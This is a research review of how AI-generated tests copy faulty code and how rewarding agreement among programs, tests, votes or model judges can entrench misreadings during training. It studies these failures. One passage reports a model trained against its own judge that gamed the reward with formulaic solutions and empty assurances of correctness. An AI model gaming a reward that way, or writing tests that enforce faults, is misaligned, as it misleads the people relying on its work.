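| Full specification as a list of rules, one test for each | 30 |

The tests written from the short statement alone never tried an invalid input, so this was mostly a problem of missed inputs. But in another task, which was to format a duration, the expected outputs were wrong. The statement did not say to leave out units that are zero. The isolated test writer expected "1h 0m 0s" where the specification called for "1h", and attempts to repair the programs with its tests never produced a correct one. Haeri and Ghelichi built their tasks around missing rules, so the rates are not typical of programming in general. Still, the results show that hiding the code from the test writer does not make up for requirements missing from the statement.

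### Real bugs and the model's preferences

Researchers can study copying mostly on its own by using faults that the model did not create. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) took 318 faulty methods (functions belonging to a class) from real Java projects, along with the developers' corrected versions. Eleven models wrote tests from either the faulty or the corrected version. Zhao and colleagues call a test misguided if it passes on the faulty method and fails on the corrected one, and effective if it does the reverse. About 94 percent of the tests that passed on the faulty method also passed on the corrected one, so passing on the faulty method does not by itself make a test misguided.

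One of the methods checks whether two pieces of text are equal. Java can store text in several types of object, and the faulty version wrongly treats "abc" in one type as different from "abc" in another. A model that saw this version wrote a test asserting that the two were different.

| What the prompt contained | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected method | 0.46% | 8.51% |
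| Faulty method | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Faulty method and a description of it by the model | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Only the model's description of the faulty method | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Neither the method nor a description | 1.62% | 2.52% |

The percentages are small because most tests don't reach the fault or don't work at all, so the ratio of effective to misguided tests matters more. Models wrote about 18 effective tests for every misguided one when prompted with the corrected method, but more misguided tests than effective ones when prompted with the faulty method. The corrected method is an unrealistically good prompt, since a developer who had it would not need to find the bug.

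Adding a description to the faulty code made almost no difference, much like adding the task statement in the experiment by Konstantinou's team. Replacing the code with the description helped more, even though the model had written the description from that faulty code. When Zhao and colleagues also asked the model to look for mistakes before describing the method, misguided tests fell to 1.91 percent and effective tests rose to 4.98 percent.

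Two people read the 318 method descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote with this improved prompt and judged that 48 preserved the bug. The model wrote at least one misguided test for 24 of the 48 methods with those descriptions, but for only 19 of the other 270.

For the last row of the table, the model saw only the method's name, its parameters and the surrounding class, yet 1.62 percent of the tests matched the fault. The surrounding code may have revealed some of the faulty behaviour. If it didn't, the model's own guess about the method must have coincided with the developer's mistake, which is the closest this study comes to independent misreading.

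Zhao and colleagues also measured how strongly models prefer misguided tests. For a test of n tokens and a method C in the prompt, they calculated the score

S = (1/n) × the sum of log P(token | C and the earlier tokens).

Three models with public weights scored the tests, and none scored tests written by models from its own developer. Each test stayed the same across prompts, and only the version of the method changed. A score closer to zero means that the scoring model assigns the test a higher probability.

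| Scoring model | Misguided tests, faulty method | Misguided tests, corrected method | Effective tests, faulty method | Effective tests, corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.21 | −1.31 | −1.30 | −1.23 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | −1.59 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.29 | −2.43 | −2.50 | −2.42 |

All three models found misguided tests more probable when the prompt contained the faulty method, and effective tests more probable when it contained the corrected one. A difference of 0.10 in log-probability per token makes a 50-token test about 150 times as probable. The faulty code therefore makes the models favour tests that match it. Part of the difference may come from tests that repeat names or constants from the code, so the scores don't prove that the models mistook the faulty behaviour for the intended one.

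Models that wrote a larger share of effective tests from the corrected methods also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests from the faulty ones, with a correlation of 0.72. A model that understands code well can work out exactly what a faulty method returns, which makes it better at copying the fault into its tests.

### Tests that keep a fault in place

Copied faults do more damage in software that people keep changing. Regression tests record a program's current behavior and fail if a later change alters it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* examines 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) from three large Python projects. The researchers planted faults by automatically altering operators, constants and return values in the changed code. These faults don't come from misreading a task, so if a test expects the faulty behavior, the model almost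 certainly copied it from the code.

The researchers kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could detect when it saw both versions of the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote one regression test for each fault. The model saw the code before the pull request and the faulty code after it, but never the correct version. A test enforces a fault if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the correct code, and reveals the fault if it does the opposite.

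| Project | Faults enforced | Faults revealed | Enforcing tests that still enforced the fault at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% | 85.5% |
| Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% | 82.8% |
| pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% | 90.9% |

Most of the remaining tests passed on both versions or failed on both. Part of the imbalance comes from how such tools accept tests. The model had up to six turns to produce a test that covered the changed lines and passed on the current code, and a test that passes on faulty code can't reveal the fault. The few tests that revealed a fault were still failing when the turns ran out. An ordinary tool would have discarded them, but the researchers kept them for the comparison.

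Mathews and Nagappan had already seen the effect of keeping only passing tests in a study of 287 faulty programs by students. Copilot, which does not run its tests, produced suites that caught the fault in 194 cases and enforced it in 12. CoverAgent, which keeps only passing tests, produced suites that enforced the fault in 171 cases. CoverUp, which does the same, produced only 91 suites, and 62 of them enforced the fault. The tools differ in other ways too, but the two that filter also rejected a combined 870 tests or suites that would have caught a fault. Copilot's result shows that a model can be given faulty code and still write the right expected outputs, at least for simple exercises. The filter discards the tests that catch the fault, and the loss is greater if the surviving tests later serve as a training signal.

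The regression-test study then followed 2,480 enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests, for up to 14 months. Nearly all the tests that stopped enforcing a fault did so because someone had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven tests began to detect their fault. The projects' own tests caught the fault at some point in 36 percent of the SciPy cases, 8 percent of the pandas cases and 6 percent of the Qiskit cases.

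This persistence is partly a result of the method. The researchers put the same fault back after each pull request, and no developer was looking for it, so a test would normally keep passing unless the code around the fault changed. Many of the planted faults were also cruder than real mistakes, and the study used only one fairly small model. The rates may well differ for real bugs, but the acceptance rule would still favour tests that enforce those bugs.

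Tests that assert faulty behavior cause trouble when someone corrects the code. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The generated test asserted that the call should raise that error. A developer who repairs the check will see the test fail and will have to work out whether the test or the repair is wrong.

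## What rewarding agreement does over training rounds

A selection rule such as CODET's can give the user a wrong program based on a misreading, but it does not change the model, so the model is no more likely to misread the next task. Training with agreement as the reward does change the model. If one training round (a cycle of generating, scoring and updating) rewards a misreading, the model generates more programs with that misreading in the next round, and more such tests if it is also trained on its tests.

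### A model with two readings

This illustrative model, which doesn't describe any particular system, extends the earlier two-reading calculation for CODET. A share q of the programs and a share b of the tests are based on the wrong reading, and every test distinguishes between the two readings. Each program's reward is the share of tests it passes, and each test's reward is the share of programs that pass it.

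A program with the wrong reading passes only the wrong tests, so it earns b, while a program with the right reading earns 1 − b. The average reward is the probability that a random program passes a random test:

A = qb + (1 − q)(1 − b).

Suppose that training makes a reading more common in proportion to its current share and to how far its reward exceeds the average. For programs with the wrong reading, the excess is b − A = (1 − q)(2b − 1). The same reasoning applies to tests, so in each round

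- q changes in proportion to q(1 − q)(2b − 1), and
- b changes in proportion to b(1 − b)(2q − 1).

Wrong programs therefore spread when most tests are wrong, and wrong tests spread when most programs are wrong. If most programs are wrong but most tests are right, q falls while b rises, and the outcome depends on which crosses one half first. At equal learning rates, runs that start with q + b above 1 end with every program and test wrong, and runs that start below 1 end with every one right. No run can cross the line q + b = 1, because the changes in q and b cancel exactly there. CODET has the same threshold for a single choice when every test discriminates.

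The table shows two runs in which the constant of proportionality is 1. Both start with 60 percent wrong programs, but one has 30 percent wrong tests and the other 45 percent.

| Round | Run 1: wrong programs | Run 1: wrong tests | Run 1: reward | Run 2: wrong programs | Run 2: wrong tests | Run 2: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 0.46 | 60% | 45% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 43% | 34% | 0.52 | 58% | 54% | 0.51 |
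| 4 | 26% | 25% | 0.62 | 63% | 62% | 0.53 |
| 6 | 7% | 7% | 0.87 | 77% | 76% | 0.64 |
| 8 | under 1% | under 1% | over 0.99 | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |

The reward rises in both runs. With small steps it can never fall, because its change at each step is proportional to q(1 − q)(2b − 1)² + b(1 − b)(2q − 1)², and neither term can be negative. A rising reward therefore shows that programs and tests agree more, but it doesn't show which reading they agree on.

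Early gains in accuracy can also reverse. Run 2 starts with mostly correct tests, and the share of correct programs rises from 40 to 42 percent in the first two rounds. But the share of correct tests falls below half while most programs are still wrong, because the tests shift toward agreeing with those programs. After that, both shares fall. Unequal learning rates change which starting points lead to correct results. If programs learn much faster than tests, they settle on the behavior that most tests expect at the start, and tests likewise settle on what most programs do if they learn much faster.

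*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simpler case of a reward with fixed error rates. It defines J as the probability that a correct answer earns the reward minus the probability that a wrong one does. If J is positive, training drives out the wrong answers and errors in the reward only slow it down, but if J is negative, training drives out the correct ones. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

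In the two-reading model, J is (1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b, so the same sign rule applies, although the speed of change differs from the one Rad and colleagues derive for their training method. Run 2 starts with J at +0.10, which would guarantee a good outcome if the tests stayed fixed, but by round 2 J is −0.08. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates may drift when the model and its reward source evolve together, in which case the current J gives only the current direction of change.

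### Sharpening

Some methods use no tests and instead reward a model when its answers agree with each other. In mathematics, for example, a model can answer the same question many times. Training then treats the most common answer as correct and rewards each attempt that gives it.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewarding agreement strengthens what the model already favours, which they call sharpening. They analyse a standard form of training that penalises the model, with strength β, for moving away from its current behaviour. If the most common answer has probability p, training to the optimum multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β) and leaves the probabilities of the other answers unchanged relative to one another.

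Suppose a model gives a wrong default answer 40 percent of the time, the correct answer 35 percent, and other answers 25 percent. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the default by about 2.7. Over three rounds, the default's probability rises from 40 to 64, 83 and 93 percent, while the correct answer's falls from 35 to 21, 10 and 4 percent. Real updates make only part of this change in each round, but He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initially most common answer still approaches 1, provided it remains the most common and each update makes it more probable.

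They compared this reward with one based on ground-truth answers when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, the majority reward worked as well as the ground-truth reward or better. With further training, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy on separate test problems fell. Tuning the settings only delayed this collapse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

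In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the same model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of a majority vote. On 22 of them, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was right. It corrected two wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong.

Strengthening a wrong answer to one problem doesn't always harm performance on others. He et al. trained the model on only 32 problems, chosen because the majority answer to each was nearly always wrong. The model converged on the wrong answers, yet its scores on two sets of competition problems improved. The researchers suspect that a small training set changes the model only locally. In their other runs, training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. The two-reading model leaves out effects between tasks because it follows a single task. A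 misreading could come to dominate one task without harming the rest, or correct practice on clear tasks could weaken the misreading.

He et al. classify running code against tests as an external reward, which doesn't depend on the model's own confidence and so avoids this limit. That holds only if the expected outputs also come from outside the model.

### A model as the judge

Accuracy can also collapse when the reward comes from a model's judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems. After each solution, the same model was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability of "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 percent, nearly as high as with training on the true answers.

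Rentschler and Roberts then continued training well past that point. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and included empty assurances, such as the claim that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answer on 10 percent of the problems prevented it, and doing so on 1 percent was nearly as effective.

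This study concerns a model judge rather than tests, so its mechanism doesn't carry over directly. An assurance in a program's comments may persuade a judge, but it doesn't change whether the program returns 4 or 2. The four-model panel's failure is still relevant because it shows that several models can endorse the same wrong answers when a model is trained to produce answers they will accept.

### Rewarding the most common output in code

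Programs are harder to put to a vote than maths answers, because two correct programs may look entirely different. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare the programs' outputs instead. For each problem, the model first writes ten inputs without expected outputs. It then writes 16 programs, which the system runs on those inputs and on the examples in the problem statement. A program's score is the share of inputs on which it gives the most common output. If several outputs tie for most common, programs that give any of them get credit.

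Suppose 10 of 16 programs for the price task implement "at most" as "below", and the other 6 are correct. The wrong output wins the vote on every list that contains a price equal to the limit. The wrong programs score 1 and the correct ones score less, so training directly on the score makes the misreading more common. With only two readings, the outcome depends on whether more than half of the programs are wrong, since no tests can offset the vote.

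Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, writing that a wrong program can score highly "when many candidates share a bug" or when the inputs miss the relevant case. A correct program can score poorly if most programs agree on a wrong behaviour. On LiveCodeBench, 44 percent of Qwen3-4B's programs with a perfect score failed the benchmark's hidden tests, as did 52 percent of Qwen3-8B's. A low score was more informative, since more than 91 percent of programs scoring 0.5 or less were wrong.

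Some of those failures have causes other than shared misreadings. In one example, the program must add up 1 + N + N² + … + N^M and print "inf" if the total exceeds a billion. All 16 programs agreed on all ten inputs, but for N = 2 and M = 29, two of them printed the total, 1,073,741,823, instead of "inf". Most of the programs were correct, and none of the ten inputs fell in the range where the two wrong ones differed.

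The table shows how training on the LiveCodeBench problem statements, without their tests, changed the models' results on the same problems.

| Model and training | Solved by one program | Solved by at least one of 16 | Solved by at least one of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 26.0% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, direct majority reward | 27.3% | 29.6% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, modified method | 36.2% | 46.6% | 51.9% |
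| Qwen3-8B, before training | 25.5% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, direct majority reward | 26.1% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, modified method | 34.7% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Direct training on the majority reward barely improved the typical program, and it reduced the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts. In the published training curves for Qwen3-8B, single-program accuracy stays roughly flat while success within 16 attempts steadily declines. Sharpening would have this effect, because it removes minority behaviours, including correct programs. Other rewards can also reduce variety. When Xu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for passing the problems' public tests, single-program accuracy rose to 32.4 percent, but success within 256 attempts fell to 36.6 percent.

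Because low scores are more reliable than high ones, the modified method discards the top-scoring half of each group of 16 programs and trains on the rest, mostly by making low-scoring programs less likely. It also limits how random the model's output can become. The gains are large and carried over to three other benchmarks. But the method doesn't help when most programs share a misreading. If 12 of 16 programs are wrong in the same way, the four correct ones have the lowest scores, so the update makes them less likely.

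### Training programs and tests together

The closest real counterparts to the two-reading model are runs that train a model to write both programs and tests without ground-truth tests. Few such runs exist, and published results rarely show held-out accuracy alongside the reward throughout training. Fan and colleagues come closest to this in ZeroCoder, where they report accuracy before and after training and track how often wrong programs are rewarded during training.

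In each round, the basic version of ZeroCoder samples eight programs and eight sets of tests per problem, and its selection rule picks the group of programs to reward. A test earns a reward if a program drawn from that group passes it. Fan and colleagues recognise that a test could earn this reward by checking nothing. Tests that every program passes would earn the most reward, and the two-reading model excludes them only by assuming that every test is discriminating.

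ZeroCoder therefore also rewards tests for catching mutants, which are copies of the selected program with small automatic changes. This makes the tests more demanding, but it can backfire when the selected program is based on a misreading of the task. A typical mutation replaces `<` with `<=`. If the selected program for the price task wrongly uses `<`, that mutant is the correct program, and a test earns extra reward for rejecting it.

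The results were good on average. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct after 150 updates. Program accuracy is an average over four benchmarks, one of which has three difficulty levels. Test accuracy is the share of the model's LiveCodeBench tests that a reference solution passes.

| Training | Program accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 84.4% |
| Programs only, rewarded by a fixed set of the model's tests | 31.1% | 87.0% |
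| Programs only, rewarded by newly written tests | 32.9% | 88.9% |
| Both, selecting programs that pass the most tests | 35.1% | 74.1% |
| Both, selecting with CODET | 36.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, selecting with *B4*, first setting | 39.8% | 75.2% |
| Both, selecting with *B4*, second setting | 36.3% | 68.4% |

Training both roles improved the programs under every selection rule, but ground-truth solutions and tests raised accuracy further, to 43.2 percent. Rewarding only the programs for passing the model's own tests made the programs worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tests were too weak to distinguish correct programs from plausible wrong ones, which seems likely given how few mutants the tests caught.

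After joint training, the tests caught more mutants, but with three of the four selection rules, fewer of their expected outputs on LiveCodeBench were correct. On the simpler MBPP problems, test accuracy rose slightly under all four rules. More demanding tests may involve harder calculations, so the decline on LiveCodeBench doesn't by itself show that misreadings became more common.

Fan and colleagues also sampled 300 training problems and measured how many of the selected programs failed the official tests. With fixed selection rules, this error rate fluctuated and sometimes rose as training went on. They call this selector drift and think it happens because the rules' assumptions no longer fit the changing model. Recalibrating the rule on ten labelled problems kept the error rate lower. A spreading misreading would also raise the error rate, and this measurement can't distinguish between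 the two causes.

These runs show that rewarding agreement between programs and tests can work, at least for a while, but they provide less evidence about what happens later. The most stable maths run by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 updates before collapsing, and ZeroCoder stopped at 150. An average over benchmarks can also rise while the model becomes more consistently wrong on a few tasks.

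### Persistent errors in fixed tests

If the tests stay the same throughout training, the model can't alter them, but it encounters the same errors in them repeatedly. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, distinguishes these persistent errors from random noise. A randomly corrupted reward may favour a wrong program in one round and penalise it in the next, so much of the effect averages out. A leaky test suite lets some wrong programs through, and it passes the same ones every time.

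Zhang measured the effect in an experiment whose main predictions and methods were preregistered. Each of ten runs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 updates. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used a larger set with about 105 per task.

The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but hardly affected accuracy on new tasks. The models trained with the larger suite finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The share of rewards that went to programs failing the larger suite stayed at around 15 percent. A second experiment doubled the training to 800 updates for two other small models and again found no growth in that share, though for one of them it probably would not have detected a modest rise.

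Training still rewarded some wrong programs. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger suite and judged about 48 percent of them actually wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or invalid inputs. Untrained models already gave most of the characteristic wrong outputs, so training seems to have selected existing errors rather than taught new ones.

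This reassuring result doesn't extend to shared misreadings. A test suite that lets a wrong program pass normally gives it the same reward as a correct one, but tests that share the program's misreading give the wrong program a higher reward in every round. Zhang's tests also weren't trained, so they couldn't drift towards the model's errors.

The kind of errors in a reward can matter more than their number. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted systematic errors in the rewards for a simple task and reported that some patterns only slowed learning, others stopped it early, and others made accuracy collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted which would happen. This fits *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in such rewards, which states that the formula for J holds only if errors depend solely on whether an answer is right. With a shared misreading, errors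 also depend on which wrong answer the model gives.

The same caution applies to a low average error rate in test labels. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) use large models to generate problems, solutions and test inputs, and take the most common output among the candidate solutions as the expected output. On TACO, where true answers were available, this vote was wrong about 5.3 percent of the time. Training on such tests still raised LiveCodeBench scores, from 60.3 to 62.9 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2 to 67.5 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model.

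Errors of this size do little harm if they are uniform. An expected output that no program returns lowers every program's score by the same amount, and the training method cancels that loss by comparing each program with the average of its group. This comparison doesn't cancel errors that favour one reading. Suppose there are 100 tasks with 20 discriminating tests each, and 5 percent of the expected outputs follow a wrong reading.

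| How the wrong tests are spread | Correct program passes | Program with the wrong reading passes |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of the 100 tasks | 19 of 20 in every task | 1 of 20 in every task |
| All 20 in each of five tasks | 0 of 20 in those five tasks | 20 of 20 in those five tasks |

Both cases have the same error rate, but in the second, training pushes the model towards the wrong reading on five tasks. Voting makes this concentration more likely, because a wrong output wins only if more solutions produce it than produce the right one.

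X-Coder has some protection because the voting solutions come from two large models, not from the smaller model in training, and the expected outputs stay fixed. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-5 attempt every task and discarded the 36.9 percent on which its programs passed none of the voted tests. This filter removes tasks where GPT-5 reads the statement differently from the voters, but keeps those where it shares their mistake. In a human review of 150 of the synthetic tasks, 87.3 percent of the voted outputs were correct, a lower rate than on TACO, and 10 percent of the tasks were not well defined.

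## An experiment with misreadings planted on purpose

Researchers can't easily follow a single misreading through training, because they rarely know in advance which statements a model will misread, or how. Chauhan and colleagues planted two known misreadings in a model, then trained it on tasks it wrote itself. They varied the source of the answer key (the outputs treated as correct during training) and measured which keys removed the misreadings.

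### The model and the training loop

The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that Qwen released with only pretraining, and which is small by 2026 standards. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that it scored 55 percent on a benchmark in which models predict what a short program returns, compared with 79 percent for the largest model in the family.

Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of two misreadings: taking "at most n" to mean "below n", and counting from 0 when a statement asks for the k-th smallest value, so that the second smallest value in [3, 5, 7, 9] comes out as 7 instead of 5. They planted the misreadings at two strengths. After strong planting, the model answered 3 percent of the "at most" test questions correctly and counted from 0 almost every time. After weak planting, it took "at most" to mean "below" in about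 75 percent of its answers and was right in 5 percent. The rest were wrong in other ways.

Each training round had five steps:

1. The model received 3,000 requests for tasks on set topics. For each task, it wrote a statement, a program and a call, which is an input for the program to run on.
2. An answer key gave the output treated as correct for that call.
3. The same model, now acting as the solver, read the statement and the call and predicted the output eight times, with some written reasoning each time.
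4. A filter kept the task only if between one and seven of the eight answers matched the key.
5. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the matching answers, including their reasoning, and the next round began.

Most runs lasted three rounds, and a few lasted up to six. In the runs on misreadings, each round used only 76 to 466 training examples.

The solver sees the statement but not the program, which makes a misreading possible. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system that trains a model on its own coding tasks, the output-prediction solver sees the program, so running it gives the true answer by definition. Pu, Weng and colleagues used the same kind of task in *Survive or Collapse* (2026) and found that training stayed stable if they admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With this check, accuracy rose from about 14 to 67 percent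 even when the reward was only agreement among the solver's answers, but it fell below 1 percent without the check. However, a program that uses `<` where the statement says "at most" also runs and gives the same output every time, so such a check would let it through.

The solvers predict outputs and do not write code. Predicting an output is similar to working out the expected output of a test, so the results apply most directly to how a model does the latter. Chauhan and colleagues had also planned to test code writing but dropped that part. A model that learns to predict 4 for the price task may or may not start writing `<=` in its programs.

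### What a task needs in order to correct a misreading

A task can correct a misreading directly only if it meets three conditions:

- The task exposes the error, which takes a discriminating input.
- The answer key contradicts the error.
- The solver sometimes gives the key's answer, because otherwise there is no matching answer to train on.

The table shows what the filter does with different calls, keys and answers in the price task when the model reads "at most" as "below".

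| Prices and limit | Answer key | The solver's eight answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 7, 9, 9], limit 8 | 2 | Seven 2s, one 3 | Trains on 2, which is right under both readings |
| [4, 7, 9, 9], limit 9 | 2 | Seven 2s, one 4 | Trains on 2, which strengthens the misreading |
| [4, 7, 9, 9], limit 9 | 4 | Eight 2s | Discards the task |
| [4, 7, 9, 9], limit 9 | 4 | Seven 2s, one 4 | Trains on the single 4, which corrects the misreading |

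Only the last row meets all three conditions. In the first row the input is not discriminating, in the second the key shares the misreading, and in the third the solver never produces the right answer.

If the solver matches the key with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the filter keeps the task with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

This is about 57 percent for p = 0.1, 8 percent for p = 0.01 and 0.8 percent for p = 0.001. A correct key is therefore nearly useless against an error the model makes almost every time. Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged, so the filter also discards most tasks on which the solver almost always matches the key.

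Fewer tasks passed the filter than the formula predicts. If a model with a strongly planted misreading is right 3 percent of the time, about 22 percent of its "at most" tasks should pass. In the first round of one run, only 9 of 461 (2 percent) did. The model's correct answers may have clustered on a few tasks, or the tasks it wrote may have been harder for it than the test questions.

Other training methods have similar filters. In *Absolute Zero*, the model gets no reward for proposing a task that the solver always or never solves. Reinforcement learning that scores answers relative to others in a group also gets no training signal from a task if every answer fails.

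### Keys with and without the misreading

Chauhan and colleagues produced one answer key by running the program that the model had written along with the statement. In all 1,302 "at most" tasks they audited over three rounds, the program left out values equal to the limit.

For the other key, they gave the statement to Qwen3-4B-Base as it was before planting and ran the program it wrote. In the first round, this key gave the correct count on 88 percent of the "at most" tasks after strong planting and 94 percent after weak planting. The program crashed on the rest.

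Accuracy on the "at most" test questions never rose above 3 percent with the key from the model's own code. The key from the original model raised it in all four runs. The four runs were two at each planting strength, with different seeds (the numbers that control the random choices in a run).

| Run | Correct before training | Correct after three rounds, original model's key | Correctly keyed tasks in training | Change in misreading, own code's key |
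|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, seed 0 | 3% | 58% | 123 | −10 points |
| Strong planting, seed 1 | 3% | 28% | 66 | −10 points |
| Weak planting, seed 0 | 5% | 23% | 149 | +8 points |
| Weak planting, seed 1 | 5% | 29% | 195 | +13 points |

The last column shows that a key with the misreading made the misreading more common in the weakly planted runs, much as expected from sharpening. In the strongly planted runs, the misreading became less common, but other wrong answers took its place. The filter may explain the difference. When a solver gives the key's wrong answer all eight times, its answers contribute nothing to training. In the first round, only 22 of 461 "at most" tasks passed the filter after strong planting, compared with 90 after weak planting.

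Much of the contrast between the two keys follows from the design. If the key contains the misreading on every task and the model trains only on answers that match the key, the "at most" tasks cannot teach the right reading. The misreading also appeared in the code on every audited task, which was less predictable, but planting it probably explains much of that result. A natural misreading may affect only some of a model's programs, in which case a key made from that model's code would sometimes be right.

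The size of the improvement is also what Chauhan and colleagues call an upper bound, because they knew which errors they had planted and took the key from a model that they knew did not read "at most" as "below". In practice, nobody has a list of a model's misreadings, and another model may share them, since errors are correlated even between models from different companies. Chauhan and colleagues did not test a key from a different model family.

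The effect had the same direction in all four runs, but its size varied. One run reached 58 percent after training on 123 correctly keyed tasks, while another reached 29 percent after training on 195. Two seeds per setting are too few to estimate how large the effect usually is, and the study's confidence intervals leave out variation between runs, which can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that three otherwise identical fine-tuning runs on a different task differed in accuracy by 7.7 points, a larger difference than any change it tested to the data or method produced. Chance is still unlikely to explain the direction of the effect, because the advantage of the original model's key was 20 to 58 points.

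In the best run, the number of "at most" tasks that passed the filter grew from 9 in the first round to 38, 76 and 114 in the next three. Accuracy was 16 percent after two rounds, 58 percent after three and 88 percent after six. Each improvement may have led to further improvement, because as the model gave more correct answers, more tasks had at least one to train on. The growing share of "at most" tasks in the training set may also explain the rise, since the whole set shrank from 401 to 273 examples over the first three rounds. The experiment can't separate the two effects. The number of tasks admitted in the first round did not predict success, since the fastest run began with the fewest.

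### Why counting from 0 mostly survived

The same key hardly affected the other planted misreading. In the run where accuracy on "at most" reached 88 percent, the share of answers that counted from 0 fell only from 100 to 96 percent over six rounds.

The main obstacle was the filter. For example, if the statement asks for the second smallest value in [3, 5, 7, 9] and the key correctly says 5, the filter discards the task when the solver answers 7 all eight times. In that run, the six rounds admitted 1, 3, 14, 15, 12 and 28 such tasks, and no round in the other three runs admitted more than 5.

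The key was also less reliable for this error. Even without planting, the original model counted from 0 on 5 to 34 percent of these tasks. In the weakly planted runs, about half of the admitted tasks had a key that counted from 0. The filter probably raised that share, because a solver that usually counts from 0 will match a wrong key more often than a right one.

In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) found a similar obstacle in reinforcement learning on mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at each of 147 problems in a set of 2,000. After 1,200 updates on the whole set, it still failed all eight attempts at more than 75 percent of those problems. Showing the original model the first quarter of a stronger model's solution raised its success rate within eight attempts from 2.2 to 34 percent. Competition problems are harder than finding the second smallest of four numbers,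 but training gets equally little from either if the model never samples the right answer. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that hints, more samples or a demonstration could start the correction, but they tested none of these.

Counting from 0 did become less common in one run. It was one of two additional runs that had the same planted misreadings, seed and first round, and differed only in which "at most" tasks the filter admitted. After four rounds, the misreading appeared in 98 percent of answers in one run and 90 percent in the other, where it then fell to 61 percent, with 33 percent of answers correct. When it first began to fall, the model had trained on only eight k-th smallest tasks, two of them with a wrong key. The number of these tasks admitted per round then jumped to 42 and later to 133.

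Chauhan and colleagues do not know why that run differed. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, describe a similarly abrupt change, in which maths problems that stay unsolved for many training steps suddenly become solvable. They compared two continuations of training from the same checkpoint that differed only in random sampling. On one benchmark, the model solved an average of 12 of 134 previously unsolved problems in one continuation and 8.3 in the other. Chance in the sampled answers may therefore have been enough to start the change in Chauhan and colleagues' run.

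### Errors the model already had

Planted misreadings may respond to training differently from natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in small models using seven training methods. The method strongly affected how easily tools that inspect a model's internals could find a behaviour, even when the models showed it about equally often. The study did not try to remove the behaviours, but it is a reason for caution about results from misreadings planted in only one way.

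Chauhan and colleagues also tracked two errors about Python that the model made on its own, without any planting. One concerns rounding, since Python rounds halves to the nearest even number. The other concerns division with one negative number. In Python, the remainder `-7 % 3` is 2, but the model often gave −1, which is correct in some other languages.

Running the model's own code gives a correct key for these errors, because they are errors about what Python does, and running the code shows what it actually does. The table shows how often the model made each error on test questions that expose it, with the two seeds separated by a slash. In the control runs, the model never trained on tasks that involve the errors.

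| Error | Before training | Three rounds, key from running the code | Three rounds, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding halves | 61% / 62% | 4% / 4% | 37% / 56% |
| Division with a negative number | 41% / 42% | 10% / 6% | 33% / 39% |

Another set of runs used the outputs that the model stated when it wrote the tasks as the key, without checking them. In the first round of one run, the stated outputs for 60 rounding tasks were right 22 times, matched the error 14 times and were wrong in some other way 24 times. After three rounds, the error rate was 67 percent with one seed and 42 percent with the other. A key with such mixed mistakes did not reliably make the error worse. The code's key for "at most", by contrast, repeated one misreading on every task.

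### New errors on inputs the model used to get right

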